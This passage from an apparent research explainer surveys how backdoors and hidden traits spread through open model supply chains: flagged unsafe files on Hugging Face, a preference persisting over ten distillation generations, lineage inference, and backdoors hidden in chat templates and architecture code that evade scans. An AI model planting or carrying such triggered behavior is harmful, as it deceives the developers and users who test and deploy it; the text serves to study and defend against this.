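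A developer who learns that an ancestor of their model had a backdoor needs to know how their model was derived from it, because full fine-tuning, LoRA and merging affect backdoors differently. But documentation gets shorter with each generation. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent model's description page was on average about twice as long as its child's.

### Unsafe files and inherited behavior

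In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) come closest to measuring real spread. They took 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had flagged as unsafe by January 2026 and looked for code, apps and other models that used them.

Many of the warnings concern pickle, an older file format that can run a program when someone loads the model. This is a different problem from a backdoor in the weights. Converting the file to safetensors, which stores only data, removes the danger of a hidden program but doesn't change the model's behavior, and a model in a pickle file may behave normally. Protect AI's categories also include models whose architecture hides a triggered behavior, but the counts of child models below don't separate these from the rest.

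Public code on GitHub referred to 3,757 of the flagged models, and 657 appeared in web apps on Hugging Face. Only 136 of the flagged models, or 0.8%, had recorded children. In the data from Wei and colleagues, roughly 2% to 4% of all models had at least one child, so developers seem to build on flagged models less than on others. The 136 parents had 419 children in total, with 22,963 downloads. Nearly half of these children came from four parents, including 100 from YOLO11, a model that detects objects in images.

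Protect AI had also flagged 43 of the 419 children, or about 10%, compared with less than 1% of all models on the site, so unsafe parents tend to have unsafe children. But a child can be unsafe without inheriting anything malicious, because its developer may have saved it in the same old format. One flagged parent, a sentiment classifier called distilbert-student, had 24 children, and only four had moved to safetensors. Most of the 24 had not been scanned, so 43 may well be an undercount of the unsafe files.

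Nguyen and colleagues didn't run the descendant models to see whether they behaved like their parents. Their study documents exposure to unsafe models but no case of a planted behavior spreading through real descendants. Establishing such a case would require a released model with a known trigger, several models that other people had built from it, and descendants of a clean version as controls. Those controls would be difficult to find after the fact, because the clean version may never have been released and its descendants would need training similar to that of the compromised model's descendants.

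### Ten generations of number lists

In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) extended the owl experiment to chains in which each model teaches the next. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 90 examples each, until all three named the owl in every answer to a set of questions about choosing an animal. Each teacher then wrote 30,000 number lists. The researchers removed any lists that contained words and used the rest to train a fresh copy of the original Qwen model, applying LoRA to the attention layers. That student wrote the lists for the next fresh copy, and each lineage continued for ten generations of students.

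The original model never named the owl in 300 answers. The first students named it in 100 of 180 answers, and the tenth generation still did so in 38 of 180. The tenth-generation rates were similar across the three lineages, at 20%, 18% and 25%.

This trait is harmless and has no trigger, so the experiment doesn't measure whether a backdoor survives. It also resembles only one kind of real lineage, in which every student starts from the same base model and learns from its predecessor's outputs. In a chain of fine-tuned models, each model starts from its parent's weights instead.

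The three lineages were also unusually favorable to transfer. The team had trained eight teachers that differed only in random seed, and all eight named the owl every time, but the share of their number lists that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. The team chose two of the three teachers because their shares were high. In another lineage, the teacher mostly answered in words, so its student had little to learn from and the preference didn't transfer. Teachers that look identical in a behavioral test can therefore have very different effects on their students.

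Vo and colleagues also looked for the trait in the students' activations. For each lineage, they calculated how the activations of the other two lineages' teachers differed from the original model's on questions about animals. They then measured how far each student's activations had shifted in that direction. By the tenth generation, the shift was still 57.5% as large as the teacher's.

The trait could also disappear from a model's answers while this internal shift remained. All the training had used Qwen's default system prompt, a short instruction that comes before the user's message. When the team removed the prompt for testing, the tenth-generation students never named the owl in 180 answers, although the teachers still named it in 75% to 87% of theirs. The students' internal shift fell to about 30% of its usual size but was still positive on every question.

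To test whether the remaining shift could produce the behavior, the team calculated the average difference between each tenth-generation student's activations and the original model's, and added it to the original model as a steering vector. At the highest steering strength reported, the original model named the owl in 19% of its answers, even without the system prompt. With a vector from a control lineage that never had an owl-loving teacher, it never named the owl.

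The internal measurement is less reliable as a detector. Students in the lineage that failed to pass on the preference also showed a positive shift when the default prompt was present, and even a direction calculated from two sets of prompts about dolphins gave positive readings. The main measurement requires the original teachers, which a downstream developer is unlikely to have. Calculating the steering vector requires only the student and the base model, but the team used questions about animals, and a developer who didn't suspect an odd preference about animals wouldn't know to ask them.

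The missing system prompt worked rather like a trigger that nobody had planted, so a developer who tests a model with one system prompt and deploys it with another could get a false sense of safety.

### Why one-step survival rates don't multiply

A simple estimate of survival over a long chain assumes that a behavior keeps the same share p of its strength at each step, which leaves pⁿ after n steps. The table applies this estimate to the owl experiment, using the first step's rate of 55.6%. The observed values for generation 5 are approximate because they are calculated from the average losses per step.

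| Generation | Answers naming the owl | Prediction by multiplying | Internal shift, relative to the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (teacher) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 55.6% | 55.6% | 75% |
| 5 | 30% | 5.3% | 62% |
| 10 | 21.1% | 0.3% | 57.5% |

By the tenth generation, the prediction is too low by a factor of about 75. One reason is that the first step differed from the later ones, because the teacher had learned from text about owls while every student learned from numbers. The later losses were much smaller, about 14% per step up to generation 5 and 7% per step after that.

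The internal shift faded even more slowly. Vo and colleagues found that it roughly followed a power law, shrinking by about 7% with each doubling of the number of generations. If that continued, the shift would still be 45% of the teacher's at generation 100. Ten generations are too few to tell whether the trait would eventually vanish or settle at some permanent level.

Multiplying survival rates across rounds can also overstate a backdoor's durability. Suppose the marigold chatbot has a French preference of strength 10 and answers in French whenever the strength is above 5. Each round of fine-tuning leaves 80% of the strength, so it falls to 8, then 6.4, then 5.1, and then 4.1. The attack success rate stays at 100% for three rounds and drops to zero in the fourth. A developer who measured only the first round would see a 100% survival rate and, by multiplying it across later rounds, calculate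 that the backdoor lasts forever.

Some steps don't have a sensible survival rate. Clean SFT roughly tripled the success rate of Hu and colleagues' command-line backdoor, which would be a survival rate of about 300%. Pirate training brought the rate for some sleeper agents close to zero. Multiplying survival rates across steps would predict that it stays near zero, but the backdoors came back with further training.

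A trait might also grow stronger as it passes from model to model. In Chaudhari and colleagues' experiment, the advertisements increased from teacher to student. But *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026), which Vo and colleagues cite, followed seven traits through repeated rounds of training, and they generally faded or held steady. In the rare runs where a trait grew stronger, the model's writing got worse.

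Multiplying survival rates across generations may not add much error to the estimated total number of affected models. Suppose a compromised base model has a family shaped like the fine-tuned models that Laufer and colleagues counted, and its backdoor survives in half of its children. If the surviving share halved again at every later step, about 44% of all descendants would have the backdoor. If nothing more were lost after the first step, 50% would. The two estimates are close because nearly four fifths of the family is only one step from the base. The difference becomes large only in long chains, such as the few that approach 40 generations.

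### Checking a model against its ancestors

A developer who has both a downloaded model and its parent can calculate the task vector, which is the difference between their weights. If someone planted a backdoor in the weights between the two releases, it must be in that difference, which greatly narrows the search. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) report in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* that Zhong and Raghunathan's (2026) backdoor detection method relies on the base model's weights and works less well without them.

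A method that examined only the difference between a model and its parent would miss a backdoor the parent already had, because subtraction cancels whatever the two models share. If the marigold rule came from the base, comparing a customer-service chatbot with that base would reveal only the customer-service training. The developer would have to compare the chatbot with an ancestor from before the compromise, and no such ancestor exists if the poison was in the pretraining data.

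The comparison also depends on knowing the true parent. Ogawa and colleagues try to work out a family tree without looking at the weights, using the fact that fine-tuning makes a model assign higher probability to its training examples. A child starts from its parent's weights, so it tends to inherit these gains and then adds its own. For a task τ, they compare models f and m by

δ_τ(f → m) = average of (S_m − S_f)

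where S is a model's average log-probability per token on examples of that task. In the invented example below, someone fine-tuned a base on math to make model A, then fine-tuned A on code to make model B.

| Model | S on math examples | S on code examples |
|---|---|---|
| Base | −2.0 | −1.8 |
| A | −1.2 | −1.8 |
| B | −1.2 | −1.1 |

B is better than the base model on both tasks but better than A only on code. A single round of training would explain the step from A to B, so A is more likely than the base to be B's parent. The sign of the difference between A and B indicates which came first, because going from B to A would mean losing a skill. The method scores every possible parent-child pair this way, then chooses the tree with the highest total score.

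On 25 small trees, most of them with seven models, the method identified the correct parent 74% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing in a seven-model tree. But the test excluded merges and gave the method the actual training examples, every model in the tree and a full list of the tasks. The team expects someone tracing a vulnerability to have only similar examples. With those, the method still did better on average than comparing the models' outputs.

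For models with public weights, an earlier method called MoTHer infers the family tree from the weights. It links models whose weights are close together and uses the shape of each model's weight distribution to decide which came first. Either method could reveal that a model's declared parent is wrong, but neither detects a backdoor.

Automated scanning is harder for planted behavior than for unsafe files, because it requires predicting how a model will respond to an input the scanner may never have processed. False alarms would also be a problem, as they were for the detector of P-Trojan's prompts. If 100 of the 2.5 million models on Hugging Face had backdoors, a scanner that caught 90 of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the clean models would raise about 25,000 false alarms. It could still give someone a second opinion on a few models, but a site couldn't remove every model it flagged.

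### Backdoors outside the weights

A downloaded model usually comes with other files, and some of these can contain a backdoor even if the weights are clean. One is the chat template, which defines the markers between messages and is often a small program that prepares the model's input before every reply. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) added backdoors to the templates of 18 models from seven families. When the trigger was present, the models' average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. Without it, they performed as well as before.

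The altered files passed all of Hugging Face's automated scans. A comparison of weights would find nothing either, because the weights hadn't changed.

Fine-tuning and merging don't change the template, so they don't weaken a backdoor placed there as they can weaken one in the weights. The backdoor passes to the next model if the developer copies the template and disappears if they replace it. A distilled student doesn't inherit the template, but it could learn the behavior if the prompts contained the trigger and the altered teacher wrote the answers.

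This matters most for quantized models, which volunteers often repackage. About 90% of quantized models on Hugging Face use GGUF, a format that puts the weights and the template in a single file. In April 2026, Fogel and colleagues counted 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories, but only 3,130 distinct templates. The average template appeared in nearly 60 repositories, and a small team could read them all. A developer can also compare a template with the one the model's original developer published. People also change templates for honest reasons, such as adding support for tools, so a mismatch doesn't prove an attack, but the difference is usually short enough to read.

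The code that defines a model's architecture can also contain a backdoor. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this in models that handle both images and text. The attack requires no poisoned training data. The altered code shifts the model's internal activations when a particular piece of text appears and adds exactly zero otherwise, so the model gives the same results as the original on ordinary tests.

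Developers often reuse one component of a model, such as the part that reads text, in image generators and search tools. If that component is compromised, it could reach products that don't appear in the model's family tree. Briglia and colleagues recommend auditing a model's code as well as its weights.

Few developers seem to make such checks. Nguyen and colleagues examined 1,156 Python files that used flagged models and found no recurring pattern of code that verified where a model came from. Some files explicitly allowed the downloaded model to run its own code.

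Backdoors in a model's template or code are easier to remove than those in its weights. A developer can load the weights from a safetensors file, run them with a trusted library's own code and use the original developer's template. This discards any such backdoor without needing to know the trigger.
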